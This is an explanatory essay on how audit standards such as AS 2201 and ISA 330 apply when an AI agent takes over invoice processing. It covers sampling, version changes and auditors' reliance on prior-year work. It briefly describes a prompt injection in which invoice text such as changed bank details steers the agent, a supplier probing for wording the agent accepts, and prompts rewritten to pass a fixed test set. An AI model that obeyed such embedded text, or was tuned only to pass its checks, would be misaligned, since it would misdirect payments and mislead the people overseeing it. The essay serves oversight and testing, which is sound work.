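# When audit assurance about conventional systems does not carry over to autonomous AI agents

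## What an audit assures, and what changes when an agent does the work

In an audit, someone who had no part in preparing a company's accounts examines them, or the procedures behind them, and gives an opinion for other people to rely on. Auditors usually build on the tests they ran last year, other accountants' reports on the company's software suppliers, and colleagues' work at a subsidiary. Auditing standards permit this under conditions developed for people and for programs that do the same thing every time. Companies have begun to give AI agents some of the work that auditors examine, and these agents don't closely resemble either. After such a change, an auditor has to decide which earlier conclusions still count as evidence and which must be established again.

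### The parts of an assurance engagement

Auditing accounts is the best-known form of assurance, in which an independent practitioner concludes from evidence whether a stated subject meets stated criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's assurance framework (IAASB, 2021) lists five elements: three parties, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. The parties are the practitioner, whoever is responsible for the subject, and the intended users of the report. They need not come from three different organisations. For example, *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a board seeking assurance about operations run by its own managers.

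The subject can be almost anything that a practitioner can identify and measure consistently, such as a year's financial results, a company's greenhouse gas emissions or a computer system. Criteria are the benchmarks it is measured against. For financial statements they come from an accounting framework, and for a compliance report from a law or a contract. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, meaning that different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so an auditor could not test an agent against "The agent acts responsibly." Before assurance can begin, someone has to write a testable criterion, such as "The agent releases no payment above $10,000 without approval from a named manager."

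Assurance comes in two levels, reasonable and limited. An audit gives reasonable assurance. *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, describes this as a high level of assurance, but not certainty. Auditors reach it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if its size or kind would matter to the people who rely on the accounts. For limited assurance, practitioners do less work and report only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. "Assurance" in a report about an AI system could mean either level, so the reader needs to check which one applies.

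### Controls, and an invented company

The example from here on is an invented company with pre-tax income of $40 million that pays 400,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging $1,200 each. Its payments total $480 million, twelve times its income, so mistakes in 1% of payments would involve $4.8 million.

Auditors rely on controls, the procedures a company runs to prevent or catch errors, because no audit team reads 400,000 invoices one by one. At this company, clerks typed in the details of each invoice. A matching program compared them with the purchase order and the delivery record, and passed the invoice if the three agreed within a fixed tolerance. An invoice that failed to match, called an exception, went back to a clerk, who phoned the supplier or the warehouse to resolve the problem. A supervisor released the payments. Auditors examined this process every year and found it sound.

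The match is an application control, a check built into software. It protects the company only while nobody can secretly change the program or add a false purchase order to the files, so it depends on a second layer, the IT general controls, which cover program changes, access and computer operations. Software does not get tired or distracted, so under PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard for auditing internal control, auditors generally expect less risk from an automated control than from one that a person performs, provided the general controls work. For the same reason, auditors who have tested an automated control in full may rely on that test in later years while the control stays unchanged.

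Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. A control is designed effectively if it would prevent or catch material errors when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people did carry it out that way. For example, a matching rule that tolerates a 50% difference in price is ineffective by design, even if the program applies it correctly every time. A sensible approval rule fails in operation if the supervisor approves the items in the queue without reviewing them.

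To test a control, auditors question staff, watch the work, inspect documents and perform the control again themselves. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest, and does not accept questioning alone as sufficient. A control can still be effective if testing finds a few deviations. But the auditor has to test it directly and may not infer that it works because no errors have turned up in the accounts. If a finance director reports six months without problems on a new payment system, that helps the auditor assess risk but does not show that any particular control works.

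Larger companies listed in the United States need two audit opinions, one on their accounts and one on their internal control over financial reporting. For the second, the auditor judges whether the controls that keep the accounts right were effective on the last day of the company's financial year. One material weakness is enough to make this second opinion adverse. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be caught, even if no misstatement has occurred.

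Companies also send much of their processing to outside providers. A company's auditor can then use a SOC report, which is another accountant's report on the provider's controls. SOC 1 reports cover controls that are relevant to clients' financial reporting, and SOC 2 reports cover security and related criteria.

### What counts as an agent

There is no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers use the word for systems that merely call a tool, systems that pursue an objective over many steps, and systems that adapt over time. Among the companies that build agents, OpenAI stresses that they accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use.

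The international vocabulary standard for AI (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This is broad enough that a thermostat might qualify. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, narrow that definition for auditors. Their audit method applies to any system that holds credentials, invokes tools and acts between human reviews, and from here on "agent" means such a system. One of their examples is a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between. They contrast it with a model that scores applications for a human who then decides, which in their view needs no more than a conventional model audit.

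Under the strict ISO/IEC definition, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. By that definition, an agent that pays invoices under a company's rules is automated rather than autonomous. Most writers use the word more loosely and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reproduces a scale from the same ISO/IEC standard that runs from no automation through assistance, partial automation, conditional automation (the system does the work while someone stands ready to take over) and high automation to full automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, bases its levels on the role left to the human user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action.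 In the middle, the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only monitor. Auditors will probably find this second scale more useful, because many of the controls they test are actions a person takes.

The invented company now brings in an agent that reads each invoice, enters the details, resolves the exceptions and releases the payments. The matching program still runs unchanged. People review the agent's work afterwards.

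The matching program gives the same answer every time it processes the same invoice, so an auditor can learn a good deal about the next hundred thousand invoices of that type from one well-chosen test. An agent built on a language model may treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next. ISO/IEC describes statistical AI, which includes language models, as producing outputs "with a given probability of error". The auditor therefore needs to estimate how often the agent makes errors, which takes more than checking whether it handles one invoice correctly.

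The agent can also choose its own steps. A clerk who has an invoice but no delivery record follows the manual and rings the warehouse. The agent might search the mailbox for a delivery note, write to the supplier, or accept a scanned receipt that arrived with the invoice. Auditors often learn a process through a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the ledger and question staff along the way. When an agent does the work, a walkthrough shows only the steps it took for that transaction, and the agent may take different steps for the next one.

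An agent may work through an account that the company first gave to a clerk or a supervisor. If it approves a payment through a supervisor's account, the log will show the supervisor's approval even though no supervisor saw the payment. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the evidence for an audit opinion on an agent usually comes from the system under audit, as logs and traces that the agent, its provider or its host could alter.

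Finally, an agent's behaviour can change without anyone at the company modifying it. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the technical components it depends on: the underlying model and its version, the data used to fine-tune it, the tools and connectors, the filters that block unwanted actions, and the hosting. The agent also depends on the company's own instructions to it (the prompt) and the documents it reads. Outside vendors may control several of these components and update them on their own schedule. An auditor can often check whether a conventional program has changed by using a list of the dates when the code was last compiled, but no single date would show whether an agent has changed.

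Auditors have managed to audit the work of clerks, who also vary, use discretion and change their habits. An agent is in some ways easier to test than a clerk, because an auditor can run it through thousands of trial invoices overnight. The difficulty is that an agent makes the kind of judgement clerks used to make, but at the volume of a program and without the repeatability that let auditors test programs so lightly. An agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout can repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier, while a clerk's misreading affects only one desk until a colleague notices.

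It is hard to tell how many companies are in this position. In Medius' *AI and Trust* (2026), a survey of finance professionals, 38% already had agentic AI in some of their finance processes, and 45% said their team often acts on AI recommendations without human intervention. Medius sells software for paying invoices, so it has an interest in the answer. *Technology industry* (2026), a survey report from the audit and advisory firm Grant Thornton, found that 38% of companies across all industries are extending agentic AI over several business units or have fully built it into their workflows. Neither survey shows how many of these agents can release money. Deloitte (2026) surveyed 200 finance chiefs at North American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue and found 93% using AI of some kind across several key functions. The use they named most often within the finance department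 (51%) was routine help such as drafting emails and organising meeting transcripts. Agents are common enough in finance for auditors to encounter them, but agents with unrestricted access to the payment system may still be rare.

### Transfer

Transfer here means using a conclusion about one system, period or part as evidence about another. Without it, every audit would have to start from scratch and would be unaffordable. Once the invoice company starts using an agent, transfer can take five forms.

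| Form of transfer | The conclusion already in hand | What someone now takes it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Across time | The matching program worked when auditors last tested it in full | It still works this year |
| Across the scope boundary | Controls over the payment system were effective | The agent connected to that system is under control |
| From vendor to client | An accountant found the agent vendor's controls sound | The agent pays this company's invoices correctly |
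| From part to whole | Separate reviews of the model, the connectors and the bank link found no problems | The assembled process works |
| From human to agent operator | Approval and review worked when clerks and a supervisor performed them | They work with the agent in those roles |

Scope, in the second row, means the systems, processes, period and criteria that a conclusion covers.

Each of these inferences requires something to be the same, or similar enough, in the old case and the new one. The PCAOB's standard requires auditors to warn in every report on internal control that projecting its findings into future periods is risky, because conditions may change or people may stop following the procedures. When auditors rely on a report about an outside provider, the same standard calls for them to check which period the tests covered, which applications and controls the other accountant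 tested, and how those controls relate to the client's own.

The forms also combine. Suppose an agent clearing an exception can choose which purchase order to enter against an invoice. The matching program compares the two and passes them, as it did when auditors tested it. Last year's conclusion about the program is still true, but it is no longer evidence that the company owes the money. That inference depended on a clerk entering the order number from the supplier's paperwork, and the agent now chooses the order instead.

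Researchers have measured how well human auditors handle several of these forms of reliance. There is little direct measurement for agents, and some of the available figures are calculations. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, with a human team, a second agent as reviewer and the provider's logs as evidence, would surface 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The result depends on two values they chose: 0.90 for the share of the reviewing agent's misses that come from failures it has in common with the first agent, since both use the same family of model, and 0.6 for the probability that the internal team reports what it finds. The calculation gives reason to worry about using similar agents to check each other, but 5.9% is not a detection rate measured in real audits. Most other claims about agents and audits are inferences about whether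 an agent meets the conditions under which a standard allows reliance.

The existing rules help least with the last row of the table because they presuppose a person. In PCAOB's wording, the auditor determines whether "the person performing the control" has the authority and competence to do it properly. The same standard treats a change in the key staff who perform a control as a factor that can affect its risk, and replacing every clerk with an agent clearly changes who performs it. But the standard also distinguishes controls that rely on an individual from automated controls, and attaches lower risk to the automated ones. A company could argue that its agent belongs with the matching program and needs less testing than the clerks did. However, the risk factors also include a control's complexity and the weight of the judgements involved in operating it, and on those grounds an agent that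 settles disputed invoices needs at least as much testing as the clerks it replaced. The second argument looks stronger. Automated controls carry lower risk because they are free from human lapses and do the same thing each time, and the agent offers only the first of these advantages. At the next audit, the good record of the company's legacy controls, meaning those designed and audited for people or fixed programs before the agent took over, will therefore reflect the work of those people or programs rather than the agent's.

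## Carrying forward last year's test of an automated control

Suppose the invented company's auditors tested its matching program in full two years ago and have relied on that result since. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking, and the last full test is the baseline. It saves work because the auditors only check each year that nobody has changed the program, instead of running trial invoices through it. The company would like the auditors to treat its agent the same way, but whether they can depends on whether the assumptions about software behind the benchmarking rule hold for the agent.

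### How benchmarking works

The rule starts from the premise that entirely automated application controls do not generally break down through human failure. Auditors may therefore carry the baseline result forward, without repeating the earlier tests of the control's operation, on three conditions:

1. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective.
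2. Testing of those general controls continues.
3. The auditors verify that the application control has not changed since the baseline.

Auditors usually rely on the company's own records to show that a program is unchanged, but those records are weak evidence if a programmer can alter the software without leaving a trace. The amount of proof auditors need therefore depends partly on the strength of the company's change controls.

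In the baseline year, the auditors might feed the matching program invoices with a wrong price, a wrong quantity and a missing delivery record, and confirm that it stops each one. The next year they would pick some software changes from the company's log and check that the right person approved each of them. They would then obtain a report of the dates on which the company last compiled its programs, and confirm that the matching program's date is earlier than their baseline test. They would also look at the price tolerance, because an automated control can depend on tables and settings outside its code. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest income and goes wrong if someone corrupts its table of rates.

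To judge how well an automated control suits this treatment, auditors consider whether they can match it to a defined program, whether the application is stable from one period to the next, and whether a reliable report of compilation dates exists. Purchased software is an especially good candidate when the vendor does not let customers modify the source code, because the chance of a change is then remote.

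Auditors must eventually establish a new baseline. AS 2201 sets no interval for this but lists factors to weigh, including the state of the general controls, any changes to the programs concerned, other related tests and the consequences of an error. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) describes three years as the generally accepted frequency and says that companies typically cannot benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue. Both statements describe practice, since the PCAOB's benchmarking paragraphs contain neither a three-year limit nor an exclusion for revenue.

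A baseline can also stop being valid when the program hasn't changed. In the PCAOB's example, a company designed a control on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. Once staff begin posting credits, which are negative, the control is no longer effective. For instance, a check that stops any batch of payments totalling more than $100,000 would let through a batch with $150,000 of invoices and a $60,000 credit, because the total is only $90,000.

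The company's matching program has the same problem now that the agent, rather than a clerk, chooses the purchase order. All three conditions for benchmarking still hold, but the auditors need a new baseline that covers a wrongly chosen order. For instance, they could create an invoice that fits two open orders but belongs to only one, and see whether anything in the process catches the wrong choice.

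### Evidence from earlier audits of other controls

Benchmarking covers only automated application controls. For other controls, AS 2201 lets auditors use what they learned in past audits to decide how much testing is needed this year. They look at how thoroughly they tested the control before, what they found, and whether the control or the process it operates in has changed. They also reconsider the ordinary risk factors, such as a history of errors in the account or a change in the volume or nature of transactions. If the risk now looks lower than in the first year, they may test less. They should also vary the tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

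For example, when a supervisor approved the payments and several years of tests had gone well, the auditors could reasonably take a smaller sample. Now that an agent approves them, the supervisor's record does not justify a smaller sample, whether or not the auditors are biased towards last year's conclusion.

The IAASB's international standard ISA 330 contains a firmer rule on the age of evidence. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) has adopted it as *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021). Before using evidence from a previous audit, auditors must find out whether the control has changed significantly, by making enquiries and by observing the control or inspecting records. If a change affects the relevance of the old evidence, they must test the control again in the current audit. Otherwise, they must test it at least every third audit, and they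 must test some controls every year so that the work does not all fall in one.

Significant risks, the ones auditors rate as most serious, are an exception. Auditors who intend to rely on a control over such a risk must test it in the current period, even if it has not changed.

The PCAOB's benchmarking has no fixed time limit but applies only to automated application controls, while the international three-year rule also covers controls that people perform. Under the international rule, a company could have its agent tested in one year out of three only if the agent went two years without a relevant change and the auditors concluded that releasing $480 million of payments without prior human approval is not a significant risk. This agent would probably never qualify.

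### Why one test can be enough for a program

The AUASB's text gives the technical reason for testing programs so lightly. Because of the "inherent consistency of IT processing", auditors can expect an automated control to function consistently unless the application, including its tables and files, changes. Similarly, the AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021) says one benefit of IT is that it enables a company to apply predefined business rules consistently.

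If the matching program applies the same fixed rule to every invoice of a certain kind, its failure rate on that kind is either 0% or 100%. One correct result rules out 100%. The auditors still need to test one invoice of each kind that the program treats differently, but not sixty.

An agent's failure rate can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, and one correct result barely narrows it down. Suppose the agent mishandles a share *p* of invoices and the tests are independent of each other. The chance that *n* tests in a row come out right is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the auditors can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

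*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table applies this formula to the company's 400,000 invoices a year, which average $1,200 each.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Invoices a year at that rate | Value of those invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 380,000 | $456 million |
| 25 | 11.3% | about 45,000 | about $54 million |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 19,500 | about $23 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 4,000 | about $4.8 million |
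| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 400 | about $0.5 million |

These rates are upper limits, and an agent that passes 60 tests may be far better than 95% accurate. The last column shows the value of invoices that could be mishandled, not the amount that would be lost, because the agent could mishandle an invoice and still pay the right amount. But the company's pre-tax income is $40 million, so a test that cannot rule out the mishandling of $23 million in invoices is not very reassuring. A single failure in the 60 tests would raise the upper limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

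The formula also requires the tests to be independent. If the auditors run one invoice 300 times, they learn how much the agent varies on that invoice and almost nothing about the others. If they test 300 invoices from five suppliers, and the agent's mistakes come mainly from misreading a supplier's layout, they have closer to five independent tests than 300. A sample that represents the year's work needs many suppliers, amounts and types of exception, with some invoices run several times to see whether the answer changes.

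Auditors already sample the work of clerks, and under ISA 330 the number of items they test depends partly on the expected rate of deviation. They need to test the agent the same way, but with much larger samples and with software running the tests. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), a list of technology problems in its standards, records a related suggestion from some stakeholders that auditors may need technology-enabled procedures to respond to the risks of sophisticated applications, including AI, in a company's financial reporting.

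### A year without known errors

The company might object that its sample is already much larger than 300. Its agent has processed 400,000 real invoices, and nobody has found a material error in the accounts.

The PCAOB's rule against inferring from clean accounts that a control works concerns substantive procedures, in which auditors check the figures themselves, for example by comparing a recorded debt with the supplier's invoice. The AUASB also does not count the absence of detected misstatements as evidence that the related controls are effective. A material misstatement that the auditors do find, however, strongly indicates a significant deficiency in the controls.

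Both rules concern misstatements that auditors look for. Neither mentions a company's own error log, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to it. The 400,000 invoices would count as tests only if someone had established the right answer for each and compared it with what the agent did, and most were never checked this way. An error log is most likely to miss errors that leave the records looking correct. For example, when the agent attaches a plausible but wrong purchase order to an invoice, the record shows a successful match, and the supplier who received the money has little reason to complain.

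Auditors can still draw a good sample from the production records. If they pick 300 invoices at random from the year, work out from the original documents what the agent should have done with each, and find no failures, the 1% limit applies to the agent's actual work that year. This is arguably better evidence than a trial in a test environment, where the agent's tools and mailbox may differ from the live ones.

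### What "unchanged" means for an agent

AS 2201 predates language models, so its condition that the control has not changed applies to an agent only by analogy. The condition would have to cover every component on which the agent's behaviour depends, and each component needs its own substitute for a compilation date as evidence that it has not changed.

| Component | Example of a change | Who can make it | What could stand in for a compilation date |
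|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer version replaces the old one | The vendor | An exact version identifier, logged with each invoice |
| Prompt | A manager adds "settle small differences quickly" | The company | A fingerprint of the text, compared with the approved copy |
| Tools | A supplier search begins to return closed accounts | The company or a vendor | The version and settings of each tool |
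| Reference documents | Someone edits the payment policy that the agent consults | Company staff | A dated snapshot of the documents |
| Incoming documents | A supplier adds a note to its invoices | Anyone who can send an invoice | Nothing, because the company cannot hold them fixed |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. The company could combine the fingerprints and version identifiers into one record, store it with every payment, and give the auditors a list of all the configurations that ran during the year. This list would be the nearest thing to a report of compilation dates. It is weakest for the model, because a customer who uses a model on the vendor's computers cannot compute its fingerprint and has to trust the vendor's label. The label may leave out changes to the filters or hosting around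 the model.

The PCAOB's point about purchased software does not carry over to a hosted agent. If customers cannot access the source code, changes are unlikely when the program runs on their own machines and stays as delivered. Customers of a hosted agent cannot access the code either, but the vendor can change the system at any time. An auditor who classes the agent as unmodifiable purchased software would be relying on a restriction that does not bind the vendor, who is the most likely to change it.

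Most companies would treat an edit to the matching program as a program change that requires approval and testing, but a payments manager may be able to edit the agent's prompt in a text box without either. If the company's change controls cover only code, auditors can test them, find them effective and still learn nothing about changes to the prompt. The general controls support reliance on the agent only if they cover every component that could affect a payment when changed.

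Only some changes to a conventional system affect whether last year's evidence is still relevant. In the AUASB's example, a change that lets a company receive a new report from a system probably leaves the evidence relevant, while a change in how the system accumulates or calculates data does affect its relevance. Auditors can usually tell the two apart by looking at what the programmer altered. With an agent, reading the change may not be enough. An instruction to write to suppliers more politely, which looks like a change of style, might also make the agent more likely to accept a supplier's explanation for a price difference. It is safer to treat every change to the model, prompt or tools as relevant until a test shows otherwise.

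Documents are the hardest component to classify. The company can lock the payment policy that the agent consults and test any revision, as with the rate table in the interest example. Incoming invoices are harder to control. The matching program reads the price from an invoice and cannot take instructions from it. A language model reads both the supplier's data and the company's instructions as text, so a sentence on an invoice ("our bank details have changed, please use the account below") might influence what the agent does. Because the company cannot lock the documents that outsiders send, it can only test how the agent responds to them and restrict what the agent can do when it responds badly.

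When the auditors cannot show that the agent stayed the same, they have alternatives to starting again. If a general control is deficient, ISA 330 allows them to check whether the problem it was meant to prevent actually occurred, or to look for another control that covers the same risk, such as reconciling the data to an outside source. For payments, a bank statement would confirm that the money left the account but not that the company owed it. Statements from the suppliers would be more useful, but they would not expose a fraudulent supplier, whose statement would match its fraudulent invoice.

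### Pinned versions and regression tests

A company can reduce these problems by pinning the model, which means arranging for the vendor to keep serving one named version until the company agrees to switch. It can also lock the prompt, tools and policy documents. After any change, it can run a regression test, in which the new configuration processes a standard set of invoices with known answers.

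Pinning the model largely meets the condition that the control is unchanged. But a single test is still not enough, as it would be for a conventional program, because a pinned model can give different answers to the same invoice. The auditors can therefore carry forward a measured limit on the error rate, such as "no more than 1% on last year's invoices, with 95% confidence", but not the simpler conclusion that the control works.

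If the agent and the kinds of invoices it receives stay the same, the auditors can still add this year's tests to last year's. Two sets of 300 tests without an error make 600, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the vendor has replaced the model, last year's tests were of a different agent, and the auditors can rely only on this year's. Pinning the model version therefore saves roughly one year's testing, for as long as the vendor keeps that version running.

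Regression tests can catch large changes in behaviour, but a small set will often miss a modest one. Suppose a new version mishandles 1% of invoices. The chance that it passes all of 60 independent tests is 0.99^60, or 55%. With 300 tests, it is about 5%. A company that runs 60 standard invoices after each update would therefore approve this version more often than not, and the errors could involve $4.8 million of payments a year.

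The standard set also becomes less informative with repeated use. If staff rewrite the prompt until all 300 invoices pass, they have fitted the agent to those invoices, and auditors can no longer use the result to set an upper limit on its likely error rate for others. The rule that auditors should vary their tests and keep them unpredictable helps with this problem. The company can have its own regression set, and the auditors can hold back a separate sample that neither the company nor the vendor has seen, replacing it each year.

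If the vendor changes the agent every few weeks, careful retesting comes close to continuous auditing, in which auditors give assurance in near real time. The IAASB acknowledges that its standards do not provide for this approach, and it has given the subject low priority. In the meantime, the company can test the agent frequently as one of its own controls, and the auditors can test whether it does so properly.

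### When the invoices change and the agent does not

Even if the company freezes every component it can and the auditors run 300 representative invoices without a failure, the 1% limit applies only to the mix of invoices they sampled from.

Suppose 98% of the company's invoices come in familiar layouts, and the agent mishandles 1 in 1,000 of those. The other 2% are unfamiliar, and it mishandles 1 in 5 of them. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, or about 2,000 invoices a year, and a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of showing no failures. The company then buys a competitor and inherits its suppliers, which raises the share of unfamiliar layouts to 20%. If the company still processes 400,000 invoices a year, the failure rate becomes 4.1%, or about 16,300 invoices. That is four times the limit the auditors calculated, although nobody has changed the agent.

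This is the same as the positive-amounts problem, but harder to notice. Someone who understands the older control can predict that it will fail once credits appear. With an agent, nobody may know which features of an invoice lead to errors, so the company may not recognise that a harmless-looking change in its suppliers matters.

Auditors can limit the effect of a change in the mix of invoices by testing each kind separately. If they know the failure rates for familiar and unfamiliar layouts, they can recalculate the overall rate when the proportions change. But the sample sizes in the table then apply to each kind, so ten kinds of invoice would need 3,000 tests without a failure to show that every kind's failure rate is below 1%. An entirely new kind of invoice has no test results, so the company would have to send invoices of that kind to a person until it has tested some.

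No sample of past invoices covers fraud well, because a dishonest supplier chooses what to send. They can try several invoices, find wording that the agent accepts, and use it every month. The PCAOB notes that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against error. For an agent, auditors would need a separate test in which someone tries to get a false invoice paid. The result would not give a failure rate for ordinary invoices.

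### From an interim test to year-end

The same questions come up within a single year. To spread out their work, auditors often test controls a few months before the company's year-end, then update the results with what the PCAOB calls roll-forward procedures. How much more evidence they need depends on the control and its test results, the strength of the interim evidence, the time between the test and year-end, and the possibility of significant changes during that time. Where the risk is low, asking the company's staff may be enough.

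For the matching program, asking the IT manager whether anything has changed would often be enough, because the manager knows and the general controls support the answer. But the manager may honestly report no changes to the agent when the vendor has made one without announcing it. The auditors would therefore also need to see the record of configurations, and should probably run a fresh sample near year-end.

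Suppose auditors test the agent in September and get 300 clean results, but the vendor replaces the model on 15 November. The auditors' opinion on internal control is as of 31 December, when the September version is no longer in use. Under AS 2201, they need not test the replaced control for that opinion if the new one has operated long enough for them to test it. By 31 December, the new model will have operated for about six weeks. If the vendor replaced the model on 20 December instead, the new one would have operated for only eleven days, and the auditors might have to decide whether that is long enough to support a conclusion.

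For an opinion on the accounts, auditors who want to rely on a control throughout the year need evidence that it worked throughout the year. The AUASB's text requires them to consider substantially different controls separately if the company used them at different times. It seems right to treat different models as substantially different controls until tests show that they behave alike. An agent that used four models in one year would then need four samples, or 1,200 tests at 300 invoices per sample.

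Running 1,200 trial invoices is cheap, but the vendor may have withdrawn the earlier models by the time the auditors arrive, leaving only the record of what those models did. The company can prepare for this by keeping the source documents and the agent's decisions for a random sample from each version's period of use. It can also avoid much of the problem by freezing the agent from the interim test until year-end, if its contract with the vendor allows that. The vendor's own audit report may not fill the gap, because it may cover a different period.

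### The international rules under revision

Standard-setters have noticed that automated controls may no longer be consistent. The IAASB's 2025 catalog gave high priority to clarifying how auditors should respond to risks from companies' use of IT. In August, the IAASB (2026) published proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards. The AUASB's consultation paper on the drafts, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), includes a question about new guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls.

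Another proposal in the same draft makes that guidance more important. At present, auditors must perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, even when they judge the risk to be low. The draft would remove this requirement and, in narrow circumstances, let auditors respond to a risk by testing controls alone. The risk could not be significant or near the higher end of the scale, and the controls would have to reduce it to an acceptably low level.

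This seems reasonable for a stable matching program, but for an agent it would remove a safeguard. If auditors today mistakenly treat an agent as a consistent program and test it once, they still have to check some of the payments themselves, and might find the errors that way. Under the draft, auditors who made the same mistake and also rated the risk as low could test the agent once and never check the payments directly. The outcome would depend largely on whether the final guidance leads auditors to ask if the control is consistent before they decide how to test it.

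The IAASB aims to finalize new standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). They would apply to financial years beginning about 18 months after approval, so auditors will probably use the current standards until 2029.

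## Why auditors keep last year's risk ratings

Auditors can rely safely on earlier work only if they notice what has changed since. They do much of this checking during risk assessment, near the start of each audit. For each risk factor, such as how complicated the company's revenue is to account for, an auditor picks a rating from a short scale and writes down the facts behind it. The team then plans more testing where the ratings are high. If ratings aren't updated, the team may test too little where a risk has risen and miss a material misstatement, and it will do unnecessary work where a risk has fallen.

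Auditors record these ratings in workpapers, the files that document an audit. Some firms copy last year's ratings and evidence into the new workpaper before anyone starts on it, and others start with a blank one. *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018) tested in an experiment whether the choice of format makes a difference. Both formats are common. Of the participants, 22% had used only pre-filled workpapers, 28% had used only blank ones, and the rest had used both.

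A pre-filled rating is a default, so it stands unless someone changes it. Auditors with pre-filled papers were less accurate on risks that had changed, because they more often kept last year's rating and worked faster. They were more accurate on risks that had not changed. Bonner and colleagues also found that a preference for accuracy reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

### An instruction that helped

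In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) repeated the experiment with 111 audit staff from several firms, who averaged 14 months' experience. The participants read about a client's current circumstances and rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five were unchanged. All participants could open last year's workpaper in a separate file.

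In the 2×2 experiment, about half the auditors received pre-filled workpapers and the rest received blank ones. About half of each group were also told that the firm's leaders wanted them to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct", without worrying about the exact number. The instruction explained that raising a rating when the risk has risen makes the team more likely to find a misstatement, and lowering it when the risk has fallen saves hours.

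For a changed risk, Bonner and Majors counted a rating as correct if it moved in the right direction. For an unchanged risk, it had to stay the same. These are the average scores:

| Workpaper | Instruction | Changed risks correct (of 14) | Unchanged risks correct (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Pre-filled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

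Without the instruction, auditors with pre-filled papers caught 53% of the changes, and those with blank papers caught 70%. The instruction raised the pre-filled group to 66% without leading them to change ratings needlessly. It also made auditors with blank papers more accurate on unchanged risks. Even the best group missed more than a quarter of the changes, so pre-filled papers are only part of the problem.

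Bonner and Majors' conclusion that the instruction fully removes the harm from pre-filling is slightly stronger than their data support. The instruction clearly helped auditors with pre-filled papers (p = 0.006). But a gap of 0.85 correct ratings remained between the two groups that received it, and with fewer than 30 auditors in each group, the experiment cannot show whether that gap is real or due to chance. The test of whether the instruction narrowed the gap gave p = 0.063, but it was one-sided, counting only results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.13.

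Preliminary results posted by USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, separate the risks that rose from those that fell. For falling risks, the instruction helped auditors with pre-filled papers significantly more than those with blank ones. For rising risks, the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the experiment had too few participants. The evidence for the remedy is therefore weaker for rising risks, where missing the change can let a misstatement through.

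A vaguer warning would probably not reduce the effect of pre-filling. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers reminded some auditors that information from earlier audits is not enough and urged them to be sceptical. Neither this reminder nor a version with an example from the task reduced the effect.

### Why the default has this effect

Bonner and Majors proposed three causes and wrote the instruction to counter all of them. One cause is implied endorsement, where staff who see last year's rating already filled in may assume that the firm is happy for them to leave it if they are unsure. Bonner and Majors cite an earlier experiment in which people chose which of two summaries to read. When one was already on the desk and the other was available on request, more people read the one on the desk, and they were more inclined to say that the experimenter wanted them to.

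Anticipated regret may be another cause. People tend to feel worse about a mistake they made by acting than about one they made by leaving things alone, and an auditor who keeps a wrong rating has only repeated last year's decision. Auditors may also keep a rating because it takes less mental effort than changing it. An auditor needs only a few facts that fit a 3 to keep it, but changing it means comparing this year's facts with last year's and then deciding between a 4 and a 5.

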